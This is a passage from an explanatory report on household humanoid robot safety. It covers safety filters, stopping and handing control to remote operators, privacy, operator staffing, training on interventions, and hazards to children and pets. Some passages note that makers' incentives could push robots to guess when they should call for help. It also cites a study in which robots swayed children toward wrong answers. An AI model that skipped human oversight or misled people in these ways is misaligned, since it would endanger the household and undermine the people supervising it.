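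The team then tried five movements on a real G1, 30 times each. The robot failed to stop 3, 1, 1, 1 and 28 times, respectively. Safe-Stop's estimates had ranked the last movement as the most dangerous, so they were useful as a warning. However, the researchers did not record the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the estimates, so this is weaker evidence than an independent count. The tests also don't seem to have included a heavy or liquid load.

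### What a safety filter assumes

A safety filter tries to keep the robot out of situations where it can no longer stop. The control barrier condition that kept a cup of water away from a laptop can also limit how fast a robot approaches a person. Suppose that the robot is walking straight towards a toddler who is standing still, and that h is its distance from a protected zone around the child. If the robot's speed is v, then h shrinks at the rate v, and the simplest version of the condition becomes

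v ≤ k × h

With k set to 1 per second, the robot may walk at up to 1.4 metres per second when it is 1.4 metres from the zone and up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, and it must stand still at the edge. To follow this limit, the robot must slow at the rate k × v. At NEO's walking speed, that is 1.4 metres per second every second, which is within the illustrative braking limit of 2.

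With k set to 2, the robot could keep up its full speed until it was 0.7 metres from the zone, but it would then have to brake at 2.8 m/s², which is above its limit of 2 m/s². If it braked at that limit without any delay, it would go faster than the condition allows but still stop about 0.2 metres short of the zone. With the 0.3-second reaction time from the earlier example, it would need 0.91 metres to stop and would end up inside the zone. If a full jug reduced the braking limit to 1 m/s², the robot would need 1.4 metres to stop, including the same delay, so even the original setting would leave no margin. The filter needs the load as an input so that it can start slowing the robot earlier.

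A filter of this kind makes three assumptions:

- Its rules cover the hazard. A limit on the robot's distance from the toddler doesn't protect the pitcher caught in the lamp cord.
- Its model of the robot and its surroundings is correct, including the weight of the load, the grip of the floor and the delay before a command takes effect.
- A safe movement still exists. If the toddler runs towards the robot at 1 metre per second and the robot is half a metre from the edge of the zone, which moves with the child, the limit with k = 1 requires the robot to back away at half a metre per second. It can't do that if the dog is lying behind it.

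In the last case, the robot has lost what Tsai and colleagues call viability, and no filter can restore it. The robot can then only choose the least harmful option, such as standing still with the jug held close to its body. Engineers should set these priorities in advance, because a filter that receives two incompatible limits may produce no command.

### Leaving a task unfinished

Once the robot has stopped, it still has to deal with whatever it was doing. Tsai and colleagues count an unfinished delivery as a safe outcome if it ends in a stable state without harm. They also argue that a robot's responsibility for a load continues after someone cancels the task. A sensible sequence for safe non-completion would be:

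1. Protect people and animals from the robot's movement and from its load.
2. Stabilise the load, by holding it level or putting it down.
3. End any process the robot has started, such as heating a pan or running a tap.
4. Move out of the way.
5. Report what it has left behind.

The order should change when a later step removes the greater danger. If oil in a pan is about to catch fire, the robot should turn off the heat first. Before it starts a process, the robot also needs to work out how it would end it. A robot that can place a pan on a hob but can't turn the knob should not cook, because it has no way to stop safely.

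In the running example, suppose the robot is carrying the full jug from the table to the counter when the toddler runs out from behind a chair. The robot slows as sharply as it can without falling, accepting some spilled water if that is the only way to avoid the child. It then stands still with its power on and holds the jug upright, close to its body and away from the toddler. Holding the jug is safer than putting it down immediately if the robot would have to bend over the child to do so. If the jug is slipping, the robot may have to lower it to the floor on the side away from the toddler.

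When the child has moved away, the robot puts the jug well back on the counter, where nobody can pull it down. If it had been filling the jug, it turns off the tap. It then walks slowly to a place where it doesn't block the door, or stays where it is if the floor is wet, because it could slip. Finally, it tells the adults: "I've stopped clearing the table. The pill organiser is still within the child's reach, and there is water on the floor. The full jug is on the counter." It gives these details because "Task failed" wouldn't tell the adults what still needs attention, and it mentions the pill organiser before the other hazards because that is the most urgent remaining danger.

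Tsai and colleagues propose testing such behaviour with water and a padded moving obstacle, while varying the load, the floor's grip and the space available. They would first find out when a safe response is still possible, then check whether the robot acts in time.

### Who can stop the robot

A stop button is useful only to someone who can reach it. A button on a humanoid's back is hard to press while the robot is walking away, and a person whose hand is caught in the robot's grip may not be able to turn it around. A high button may be out of reach for a wheelchair user. A separate wireless button by the kitchen door would help, provided the robot also stops when it loses its wireless connection to the button. Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with their humanoid in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

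People also need to know what each stop button does. On one legged robot, the emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors, and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* warn that the robot may then slide or fall on stairs and slippery floors. Rainbow Robotics says the button on the robot's rear instead puts the joints into a damped mode, and the robot may settle to the ground. A trained operator can learn the difference, but a frightened guest is likely to press whichever button is closer.

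A button that cuts power is particularly dangerous on a humanoid, because the person pressing it stands where the robot may fall. A toddler might press it as a game. The easiest button to reach should therefore trigger a controlled stop. The robot still needs a separate button that cuts power in case its software fails. That button should preferably be out of a child's reach and have a clear warning that the robot may fall.

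People can use a spoken command when the robot is out of reach, and a guest is likely to shout "Stop!" without knowing the robot's name. The robot should obey this from anyone, including a child, without checking who is speaking. It will sometimes react to the television or to a parent talking to the dog, but a brief pause does little harm if the robot stops safely. Voice can't be the only method, because some people can't speak clearly and the owner may have muted the microphones. "Stop" can also mean that the robot should let go of someone's caught fingers or that it should keep hold of a jug it is carrying. The robot should use its touch sensors to tell these cases apart, and it should accept "let go" as a separate command.

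None of these controls can replace automatic protection. Doosan Robotics' *Emergency Stop* describes an emergency stop as an additional measure, not a safeguard in its own right. In a home, the adults may be in another room, and the toddler won't know anything is wrong.

Restarting needs more care than stopping. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a guide for its research robots, warns that a robot may immediately set off for its old destination after a reset. A parent who has just lifted a toddler out of the way would not expect that. After someone releases the emergency stop button, a household robot should stay still until an adult gives it a new instruction, and it should say aloud what it is about to do before moving.

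## Handing control to a person

A robot that has stopped safely may still be unable to continue. Suppose it is holding the full jug in the kitchen, the counter is covered with shopping, and its planner has found nowhere else to put the jug. The two adults have gone upstairs, and the guest is minding the toddler. The robot needs a person to make a decision for it or take control of its arms. This handover can go wrong even when the robot and the person are both competent, because each has information the other lacks.

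### From the call to the return of control

A robot that needs help first has to choose whom to ask. If it needs space on a kitchen counter, a guest standing nearby could clear some in seconds, but a robot that deals only with its owner's account would ignore her and notify the owner upstairs. The robot should ask any adult in the room for help with a physical problem, but a decision about the household's rules or belongings needs someone with the authority to make it.

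The robot then has to reach the person it calls for help. The owner's phone may be on silent, or the Wi-Fi may be down. An operator's equipment can also fail, as when heat shut down that of Tau's operator during the MIT Technology Review reporter's first cleaning. The robot should treat a call as answered only when a person responds, and try someone else if no one responds within a fixed time.

The helper has to understand the situation. A remote operator might see a jug and a crowded counter, but not the toddler behind the robot. Along with the camera image, the robot should send a short summary of what it was doing, what it is holding, who is nearby, what it has already tried and how long it can wait.

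Before a person moves the arm, the robot must give that person sole control of it. NEO can take commands from its own software, a 1X employee or an owner with a headset. If two controlled the same arm at once, it might move in a way that neither commanded. The safety filter should keep running no matter who is in control, and anyone in the room must still be able to stop the robot.

Both sides should confirm the transfer of control. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends a three-part exchange in which one pilot says "you have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the original words. A household robot holding a jug could likewise keep it still until the operator has confirmed that the picture is live and the controls respond. The robot should also tell the people in the room who is now controlling it.

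The connection can still fail while the operator is controlling the robot. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently because its teleoperator had disconnected. If that was the cause, the robot's software did not take over balancing in time. Tau divides the work more sensibly. Its operator controls the robot while software helps with balance and the motors, according to Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco*.

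Handing control back to the robot is risky because its map of the room is out of date. If the operator has moved the pill organiser to a shelf, the robot may still look for it on the table. Before it resumes, the robot should scan the room again, discard any half-finished movement and say what it will do next. The operator should stay connected until the robot has resumed safely, and then the video should stop.

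### 1X's Expert Mode

1X calls its remote help Expert Mode. On its product page, 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner books a session with a company "Expert", who does the chore and helps the robot learn it. The Expert steers the robot's body, so the page's phrase "remotely supervise" understates the role. Fortune (2025) gives vacuuming and cleaning the bathroom as examples of chores that need this help.

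Press reports describe the procedure in more detail than 1X's own pages do. According to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the Experts are 1X employees who work in the United States. After booking a session, the owner must also admit the Expert by voice or phone when it begins. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* notes that the Expert can hear what the robot hears as well as see through its cameras. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* adds that the operator can't send NEO into a no-go zone. The robot's ear rings change colour during a session, but 1X's product page says only that they show states such as battery level and attention.

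Requiring approval at the start of each session is a good safeguard, because an owner who booked help on Monday may have visitors by Thursday. Approval by voice is weaker if NEO accepts it from anyone who speaks. 1X does not seem to have explained how NEO checks that the speaker is the owner.

An owner who pilots NEO herself can also use the headset and controllers to demonstrate tasks to it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. She knows where the pill organiser belongs, and no stranger has to see inside her kitchen. But she has less practice than an Expert, and she may be unable to take over when the robot gets stuck, for example because she is on a train.

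Expert Mode's main weakness is that it works by appointment. Booking ahead is fine for laundry, which can wait, but not for a robot that is already holding a full jug with nowhere to put it. 1X's pages don't describe an operator on call for such moments. It is also hard to predict how often they will occur, because 1X has not specified which functions will work without human help at launch, according to a summary by the technology site OODA Loop. Børnich says that NEO can't pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp, Road to VR reports, so even an Expert presumably couldn't use it to move a hot pan.

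### Tau's operators

At Tau, staff bring the robot to the customer's home, and an operator at the company's facility controls it in real time. According to Newsit, the robot needs an operator's help to load the dishwasher, make a bed, clean the toilet or scrub the bathtub.

Because the operator has been watching throughout the visit, Tau skips several steps of the handover. It doesn't need to find someone to take over, and the operator already knows where the dog is. CBS News reports that operators wear virtual-reality goggles and can trigger a "safety mode" in which the robot lies down. Lying down is reasonable for a failing robot on a clear floor, but it would be dangerous if a toddler were beside the robot or if the robot were holding a jug.

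Constant supervision requires a paid operator to watch through the robot's camera for the entire visit, but the customer knows this beforehand and can put away letters and medicines. When a robot kept in the home calls for help without warning, the household has no chance to do this.

### What a remote operator can see and feel

Even a short delay before the operator sees a movement on screen makes remote control harder. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), MacKenzie and Ware had people move a cursor to targets on a screen. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, they took 64 percent longer and made about three times as many errors. In *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (2007), a review of research on remotely controlled robots, Chen, Haas and Barnes report that when the delay exceeds about a second, operators stop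 steering continuously and make a small movement, then wait to see the result. This is slow but workable when the robot is handling a jug on a table. The operator can't react in time if a toddler runs under the arm, so the robot itself has to handle anything that fast.

According to the same review, a narrow camera view makes it harder to judge distances and notice obstacles at the side. NEO's two wide-angle cameras help, but both are in its head, so the operator can't see what is behind the jug. Road to VR argues that an operator with a headset and two hand controllers also can't feel whether a surface is soft or fragile, and has to rely on sight. This may be partly why NEO took two minutes to fold one garment with a person steering.

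Operators also get tired. In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (2022), Biener and colleagues had 16 people do their normal desk work in a headset for a week. The participants reported a higher workload and more eye strain than in a week at an ordinary screen. Two others dropped out on the first day because they felt ill. Headsets have improved since then, but steering a robot near a child is more demanding than desk work.

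An operator who joins in the middle of a task needs time to work out what is going on. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct where the cars were. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

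A remote operator who takes over a robot in a kitchen has to understand an unfamiliar scene from video. A reasonable guess is that the operator would need ten seconds to learn where things are, and longer to judge how a toddler is moving. That is too slow to prevent an accident that is about to happen, so the robot has to stop before it calls the operator.

### Calling for help opens a camera

A call for help can also harm people's privacy. The guest with the toddler hasn't agreed to let a 1X employee watch her, but the robot may need to show her on camera to get help with the jug. The robot may leave a danger unresolved if it never calls, but a clumsy robot that shares its camera feed whenever it has trouble will put the home under regular observation.

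The available remedies reveal different amounts.

| Remedy | What the helper learns | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask someone at home first | Only what they can already see | Nobody is home, or only a child is |
| Send a text question | What the robot describes | The robot has misunderstood the scene |
| Send a still image | One moment from one angle | Something in the scene is moving |
| Show a masked live view | Movement, with people or private areas obscured | The mask hides something the operator must avoid |
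| Open a full view under an emergency agreement | Everything in front of the cameras | The robot mistakes an ordinary situation for an emergency |

The robot should start with the way of getting help that reveals the least, and try another only if that fails. For the jug, it can ask the guest to clear a space. If she is busy with the toddler, it can text the owner, "The counter is full. May I put the jug in the sink?" If the owner needs to see the sink, a still image cropped to the sink is enough. The robot needs to send live video only if somebody has to steer it.

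When a robot asks for help in text, it can describe only what its software has detected. If it has missed a lamp cord wrapped around a pitcher, it will ask where to put the lamp, and the helper will have no way to know that moving the lamp could pull the pitcher over. A picture would let her notice the cord.

Masking the camera image must not hide obstacles. An operator steering the robot's arm needs to see where a toddler is but doesn't need to recognise her, so blurring people is safer than removing them from the picture. The operator can also work with a sharp image of the area around the robot's hand and a coarse outline of everything else.

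Emergencies are the hardest case. Suppose one of the adults has collapsed in the bathroom, which is a no-go zone, and doesn't answer when the robot calls to him from the hallway. He could die if the robot keeps its cameras off. But if it turned them on whenever it suspected a fall, it would eventually broadcast someone who was only lying in the bath with headphones on.

Residents should agree in advance, while everyone is well, on which signs count as an emergency, whom the robot contacts and whether it may enter a no-go zone. When it detects one of these signs, the robot should first ask aloud whether the person needs help and wait a short time for a reply. It can then open a voice call to a relative, and send pictures only if the relative still can't tell what has happened. The access should end when the emergency does, and the company should not use any recording for training.

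Guests can't take part in such an agreement. If somebody is unconscious on the floor, the danger to life justifies showing a guest on camera even without her consent. An unfinished chore doesn't justify this. If a guest objects to the camera and the only problem is a full counter, the robot should put the jug in a safe place and leave the table uncleared.

### How many operators a fleet needs

Driverless taxis provide the best available figures on remote help. Waymo's cars send questions to remote staff, who can look through the cameras and suggest a route while the car's software keeps driving. Cruise, a former competitor, said in 2023 that its cars used remote assistance every four to five miles, for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time. It had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so at 3 percent each assistant would have been busy roughly half the time. Waymo told a US senator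 in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

These are the companies' own figures, and a car's question is often easy to answer, such as whether a lane is closed. A household robot may need someone to move its hands for several minutes. Suppose that 100 robots are working at once, each calls for help every two hours on average, and each case takes an operator 6 minutes. That makes 50 calls an hour, and the average workload is

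a = 50 calls an hour × 0.1 hours per call = 5

This means that five operators would be busy all the time on average. Five would not be enough, because calls arrive irregularly and the queue would keep growing. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the chance that a caller has to wait when c operators are on duty:

P(wait) = X / (S + X)

X = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

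The mean wait, including callers who get through at once, is

mean wait = P(wait) × 6 minutes / (c − a)

With six operators, X is 130.2 and S is 91.4, so P(wait) is 130.2 / 221.6, or 0.59. The mean wait is 0.59 × 6 / 1, or about 3.5 minutes.

| Operators | Share of time busy | Calls that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 3.5 minutes |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 58 seconds |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 20 seconds |
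| 10 | 50% | 4% | 3 seconds |

Increasing the number of operators from six to eight cuts the mean wait from 3.5 minutes to 20 seconds, but some callers would wait much longer than the mean. About a quarter would wait more than five minutes with six operators, and one in ten would still wait more than a minute with eight.

The formula assumes that calls arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that case lengths follow a particular pattern (most are short and a few are long), that any operator can take any call in order of arrival, and that no caller gives up. The result is sensitive to its inputs. If cases averaged 9 minutes instead of 6, the mean wait with eight operators would rise from 20 seconds to about 14.5 minutes.

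The least realistic assumption is that robots ask for help independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also said the surge in requests caused a backlog and delayed replies, which added to the congestion. Household robots could all need help at once after a faulty software update, or because many households clear the table at about the same time.

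A maker can shorten the wait for urgent calls by having operators answer them first. With six operators and one call in 20 urgent, the mean wait falls to about 37 seconds for urgent calls and is about 3.7 minutes for the others. This depends on the robot correctly judging what is urgent, so a call from a robot that hasn't detected a toddler will go to the back of the queue.

At an assumed $25 an hour, eight operators cost $200 an hour, or $2 for each hour that a robot works. A robot that works four hours a day therefore costs about $240 a month to staff, nearly half of NEO's $499 monthly subscription. Employing six operators instead of eight saves about $60 per robot per month, so a company short of money will be tempted to let its customers wait.

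### When nobody answers

A robot should never treat a lack of reply as permission. Before it calls for help, it should put itself and its load in the safest state it can reach unaided, since it can't know how long it will wait. NEO's battery lasts about four hours, so it can't hold a jug indefinitely. If the sink is empty and out of the toddler's reach, the robot can put the jug there and then ask what to do next.

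Each call also needs a time limit that suits the danger. A question about a mug can wait all afternoon. If the pill organiser is within the toddler's reach, the robot should speak to every adult in the home within seconds and keep trying. If the limit passes without an answer, the robot should carry out its fallback, leave the task unfinished and send a message that names any remaining hazard. It should not keep ringing about the mug, because the owner might silence all its calls. If a person may be seriously hurt and none of the agreed contacts answers, the robot should call the emergency services, provided the household has allowed this and the robot can give the address.

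### Interventions as training data

Each time a person takes over, the robot's maker gains a useful recording that starts from one of the robot's own mistakes and shows how to recover. Ordinary demonstrations mostly show people doing a task well, so a robot trained on them may have no example of what to do after a mistake.

ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method, is an early example of software that decides when to request such corrections. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues trained several copies of a control model. The system called a person if the copies disagreed strongly, which suggested an unfamiliar situation, or if the robot's chance of finishing the task, estimated separately, was low. It handed control back once the robot's proposed movements were close to the person's and its estimated chance of finishing had risen. The engineers first chose how much of the time people should be in control,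 and the software set its thresholds to match.

Ten volunteers then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a game that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the volunteers' performance by 58 percent and the robots' by 80 percent. The study was small and simulated, but it measured how requests for help affect the person who receives them, which most research on monitors leaves out.

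More recent work applies the idea to VLAs. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by people who take over mid-task. A second model estimates whether each action brought the robot closer to finishing, so the VLA can learn to prefer the actions that did. The company reports that on some of its hardest tasks, the method more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections. The 2026 system by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy also learns from such corrections.

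Companies are now collecting such data in customers' homes. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau records video, depth and every movement command its operators send. In the same article, the head of a data company estimates that robotics firms spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data. The recording of a $30 cleaning may therefore be worth more to Tau than the fee. In an opinion piece about NEO, Crowe calls teleoperation "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline".

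This gives makers a reason to have people take over more often than the household needs, especially in unusual homes that would add variety to the data. Staffing costs give them a reason to have robots guess instead of calling for help. Neither incentive depends much on how dangerous the situation is. ThriftyDAgger's share of human control can be adjusted, which shows how easily a company could set the rate of calls to suit its budget.

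It is unclear how long the arrangement will last. CBS News reports that Tau expects to phase out its operators around 2028 or 2029, but PYMNTS says the company has no stated plan to do so. If corrections work as well as Physical Intelligence reports, robots should need fewer of them for common chores. The remaining calls will then involve more unusual problems, which take longer to solve. If a maker cuts staff in proportion to the drop in calls, customers could wait longer for help.

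Corrections can also teach bad habits. An operator who can't feel what the robot is touching may grip too hard, and a model trained on the recording will copy the grip. An operator may put a pill organiser in a convenient drawer that a toddler can open. Makers should check what happened to people and objects after each intervention before they train on the recording. They should also log why the robot called for help and let every resident read the log, so that the household can see whether the robot is asking for help it doesn't need.

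## Children and pets

When a robot asks for help, the only person at home may be a child. A toddler can't judge whether a jug is too full, and an older child may confidently give a wrong answer. Children are easier to injure than adults, and they do things to robots that adults rarely do. Pets are also easy to injure, and people can't explain the robot to them.

### Climbing, pulling and fingers in joints

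An adult-sized robot's hands hang at about the height of a toddler's head, so a swinging arm that would bump an adult's thigh can hit a toddler in the face. Toddlers also change direction without warning and sit down in doorways, so a robot can't predict their path from their last few steps as well as it can an adult's.

Children treat robots as things to play with. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues reported in 2015 that children persistently blocked a robot in a Japanese shopping centre, and that some kicked or punched it. A child at home has much more time to do this, and may also hang from the robot's arm.

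A light robot is easy to pull over. Suppose a robot weighs 30 kilograms, like NEO, and, for illustration, that its toes are 12 centimetres in front of its centre of mass. A 12-kilogram toddler hangs from its hand, which is 50 centimetres in front of the centre of mass and so 38 centimetres beyond the toes. The child's weight tips the robot forward with a torque of about 12 × 0.38 = 4.6 kilogram-metres, while the robot's own weight holds it back with 30 × 0.12 = 3.6. Unless the robot leans back or steps forward, it falls on the child. It should keep its arms close to its body when a small child is near, so that the child has less leverage and the arms are harder to grab.

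A closing joint can trap a finger. European toy rules require that any gap in a hinge wide enough for a 5-millimetre rod also admit a 12-millimetre one, so that the hinge can't close on a finger. A robot's elbow could follow the same rule, or a cover could seal the gap. Neither solution works for the fingers of the robot's hand, which have to close on objects, so the hand needs to sense a small finger in its grip and open.

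### Seeing a child on the floor

A robot with cameras in its head can lose sight of a child at its feet. If the cameras are 1.55 metres above the floor and can see down to 45 degrees below the horizontal, anything of height z disappears from view when it is closer than

distance = 1.55 − z

A standing toddler 85 centimetres tall drops out of the robot's camera view at 0.7 metres, a crouching one at about 1 metre, and a dog lying on the floor at 1.3 metres. Wider lenses or a tilted head would shorten these distances, but a laundry basket in the robot's arms would lengthen them. The robot therefore has to remember that a child was there and treat the spot as occupied until it has looked again. Distance sensors near its feet would be better, since they can detect an obstacle without identifying it.

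Recognition software may also be worse at finding children. In 2023, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors of the kind used in driverless cars and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The tests used street scenes and older software, so the figure doesn't carry over to a kitchen. But the likely causes also apply in a home, where a child takes up less of the picture than an adult and furniture hides more of her. A child under a blanket or behind a curtain has no visible outline.

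A cat can fit inside a laundry basket or washing machine drum, and a robot doing the laundry might start the cycle with the cat inside. Its camera may not distinguish dark fur from dark towels. The robot should check the drum before closing the door, preferably with an infrared sensor that detects body heat, and stop if it senses unexpected weight or movement.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

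A robot will sometimes fail to detect a child, so designers also have to limit the harm that contact can do. Makers of collaborative robots, industrial arms that work beside people without a fence, use power and force limiting. They restrict the arm's speed and strength so that a collision stays below a set force and pressure for each part of the body. These limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that covers 29 places on the body and aims to keep contact below the onset of pain.

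Many of the pressure values trace back to one experiment in Germany. *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, from the country's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), describes how researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy people with steadily increasing force until it hurt. The median pain threshold was 15 newtons on the chewing muscle, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag, and 58 newtons on the pad of the index finger. The chewing-muscle threshold was 9 newtons or less for a tenth of the participants and 26 or more for another tenth.

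The participants were 18 to 66 years old, and 40 of them were metal workers, who had higher thresholds. Age made little difference within that range, but that doesn't justify extending the results to a six-year-old. DGUV warns against applying the results directly to sick people. In a later report, DGUV (2019) calls most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 provisional, because the committee lacked a complete set of verified values.

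Later research has not filled the gap for children. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* measured pain from sudden impacts, which the German probe had not tested, but only in 37 adults aged 19 to 32. Samarathunga (2025) reviewed 15 years of research in *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Setting* and found that safety thresholds are still based on too narrow a demographic range. The German standards body DIN says on its project page *Collaborative Safety* that a revision of the biomechanical values began in June 2025. Testing pain thresholds on toddlers would be unethical, so limits for children will have to come from dummies, computer models and accident records.

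### What a collision does to a child

Crash tests offer better evidence. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled mobility robot into two dummies, one representing a child of three to five (1 metre tall, 15 kilograms) and the other an average man. The robot weighed 60 kilograms alone and 133 with a dummy passenger.

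| Impact speed | Child's head: serious injury | Child's chest: serious injury | Man's shin: fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | Very low risk | No significant risk | 8% |
| 1.5 m/s | Very low risk | No significant risk | 15% |
| 3.1 m/s | 14% | 32% (60 kg robot), 51% (133 kg robot) | 33% |

A robot that would break a man's shin would hit a child in the head or chest. The table doesn't cover the fall that may follow a collision. When the child dummy fell, its head hit the concrete hard enough in 7 of 14 trials to make serious injury more likely than not. Slower collisions didn't reliably prevent this. Real children would probably do somewhat better, because a dummy can't put out its hands or recover its balance.

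In Paez-Granados and Billard's computer model of head impacts, the risk of a skull fracture in children aged 3 to 12 reached 5 percent at a closing speed of 1.41 metres per second, almost exactly NEO's walking speed. If a child is running towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot would have to move at about 0.4 metres per second or less to keep the closing speed below that level. The model also predicts concussion in small children at only 0.15 metres per second, which is hard to reconcile with the very low head-injury scores in their crash tests at 1 metre per second. The crash-test dummy couldn't show internal head injuries, so the prediction is a reason for caution, but it is too uncertain to use as a speed limit.

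Makers often present low weight as a safety feature, but it does little for a child's head. In a simple spring model of a collision, the peak force is

F = v × √(μ × k), where μ = m₁ × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here v is the closing speed, k is the stiffness of the surfaces, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses that collide. The dummy's head weighed 2.7 kilograms, so μ is 2.65 for a 133-kilogram robot and 2.48 for a 30-kilogram one. The lighter robot's peak force is only about 3 percent lower, because μ depends mostly on the smaller mass. This agrees with the researchers' finding that a robot's mass hardly mattered above 20 kilograms, and that risks fell substantially only below 10. An arm that gives way on impact can behave like a much lighter object.

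Softness and speed matter far more than weight. In the researchers' model, replacing hard plastic with rubber cut peak head acceleration by up to 82 percent. NEO's soft body therefore probably protects a child better than its low weight does, provided the padding covers the hands and elbows and the robot isn't carrying something hard, such as a glass jug, that could hit the child.

Figure AI develops humanoid robots for factories and homes. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him in September, days after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. According to Futurism, the complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and cut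 a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel also claims that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors, Thubron writes in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*.

Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods that it would disprove in court. No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported by late 2026. As head of product safety, Gruendel knew the robots better than outsiders do, but he is also seeking damages. His claims need independent tests before anyone relies on them. A maker that wants parents' trust could show whether the claims apply to its own robot by publishing such tests with a child dummy.

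### Children who believe the robot

A robot can also endanger a child by being wrong. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is obvious, but everyone else in the group has agreed beforehand to give the same wrong one. In the new version, the others were three Nao robots, each 58 centimetres tall, which gave wrong answers in 12 of 18 rounds.

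The researchers tested 60 adults in three groups of 20. Adults who sat with three people made more mistakes than adults working alone, and 83 percent of those mistakes matched the three people's answer. Adults who sat with the robots did as well as those working alone. Of 43 children aged seven to nine, 22 sat with the robots and 21 worked alone. The children with robots made more mistakes in the 12 misleading rounds, and 74 percent of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. Since two of the three lines were wrong, random mistakes would have matched about half the time. In the other six rounds, the children with robots did no worse than those working alone, so the robots were not merely distracting them.

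This is good evidence that robots can sway children, but it doesn't show how strongly one household robot would. A child at home usually faces a single robot, and Asch found that the pressure to conform drops sharply when even one member of the group disagrees. A parent who contradicts the robot may therefore be enough to weaken its influence. Vollmer and colleagues didn't test children alongside other children, so they can't say whether robots are more persuasive than friends. They also acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots. Children could defer in the same way at home, where the robot belongs to their parents.

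Other studies complicate the contrast between children and adults. Salomons and colleagues (2018) had 30 adults play a game with three robots. The game had no objectively right answers. Adults who saw the robots' choices switched to them 29 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who didn't, though many stopped after the robots turned out to be wrong. Adults may therefore resist robots only when they can see the right answer for themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, children aged three to six heard a robot and a person name unfamiliar objects. They tended to prefer the robot's names if both had been reliable, but older children were more inclined to trust the person once the robot had made mistakes. A robot that admits its errors aloud might help children learn when to doubt it.

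Children also confide in robots. Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati reported in 2011 that preschool children were about as willing to share a secret with a small humanoid robot as with an adult. In 2022, researchers at the University of Cambridge had a Nao robot ask 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their wellbeing. The robot's questions were more likely to reveal possible problems than questionnaires that the children or their parents filled in. Neither study took place in a home, and both used small, friendly robots that the researchers had introduced.

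Such confidences might bring bullying or abuse to light. But a household robot may store what it hears, and its owner may be the person the child is afraid of. The robot should never promise to keep a secret. It should tell the child in simple words that grown-ups may be able to find out what she says, and it should not question her for more. If she describes abuse, it could offer to connect her to a children's helpline. Whether it should also alert someone itself is harder to decide, because its software may misunderstand a story or a game, and an automatic message to the wrong parent could put her in danger. Makers should settle this with child-protection specialists before they sell a robot that talks to children. (Privacy law for children is a separate matter, covered with consent.)

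### Dogs and cats

Tsai and colleagues include animals among those a household robot must not harm, giving the example of a robot that carries a hot drink past a dog. ISO 13482 also takes domestic animals into account. Data on how often robots hurt pets are harder to find. The main American system for tracking injuries from consumer products collects cases from hospital emergency departments, so it doesn't count a cat whose crushed tail is treated by a vet. Robot makers could collect reports of injured pets from owners and publish the totals.

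Animals respond to robots in different ways. In a 2020 study by researchers at Yale, dogs sat on command more often for a Nao robot than for a loudspeaker that gave the same order. A household robot might therefore be able to call a dog away from broken glass. But the dogs in the study met the robot in a laboratory, with their owners present. At home, a dog guarding its bowl may growl at a robot that tries to pick up the bowl, and a frightened dog may bite whoever is nearest, including a toddler. The robot should leave food bowls and occupied dog beds alone, and back away slowly if the dog growls or stiffens.

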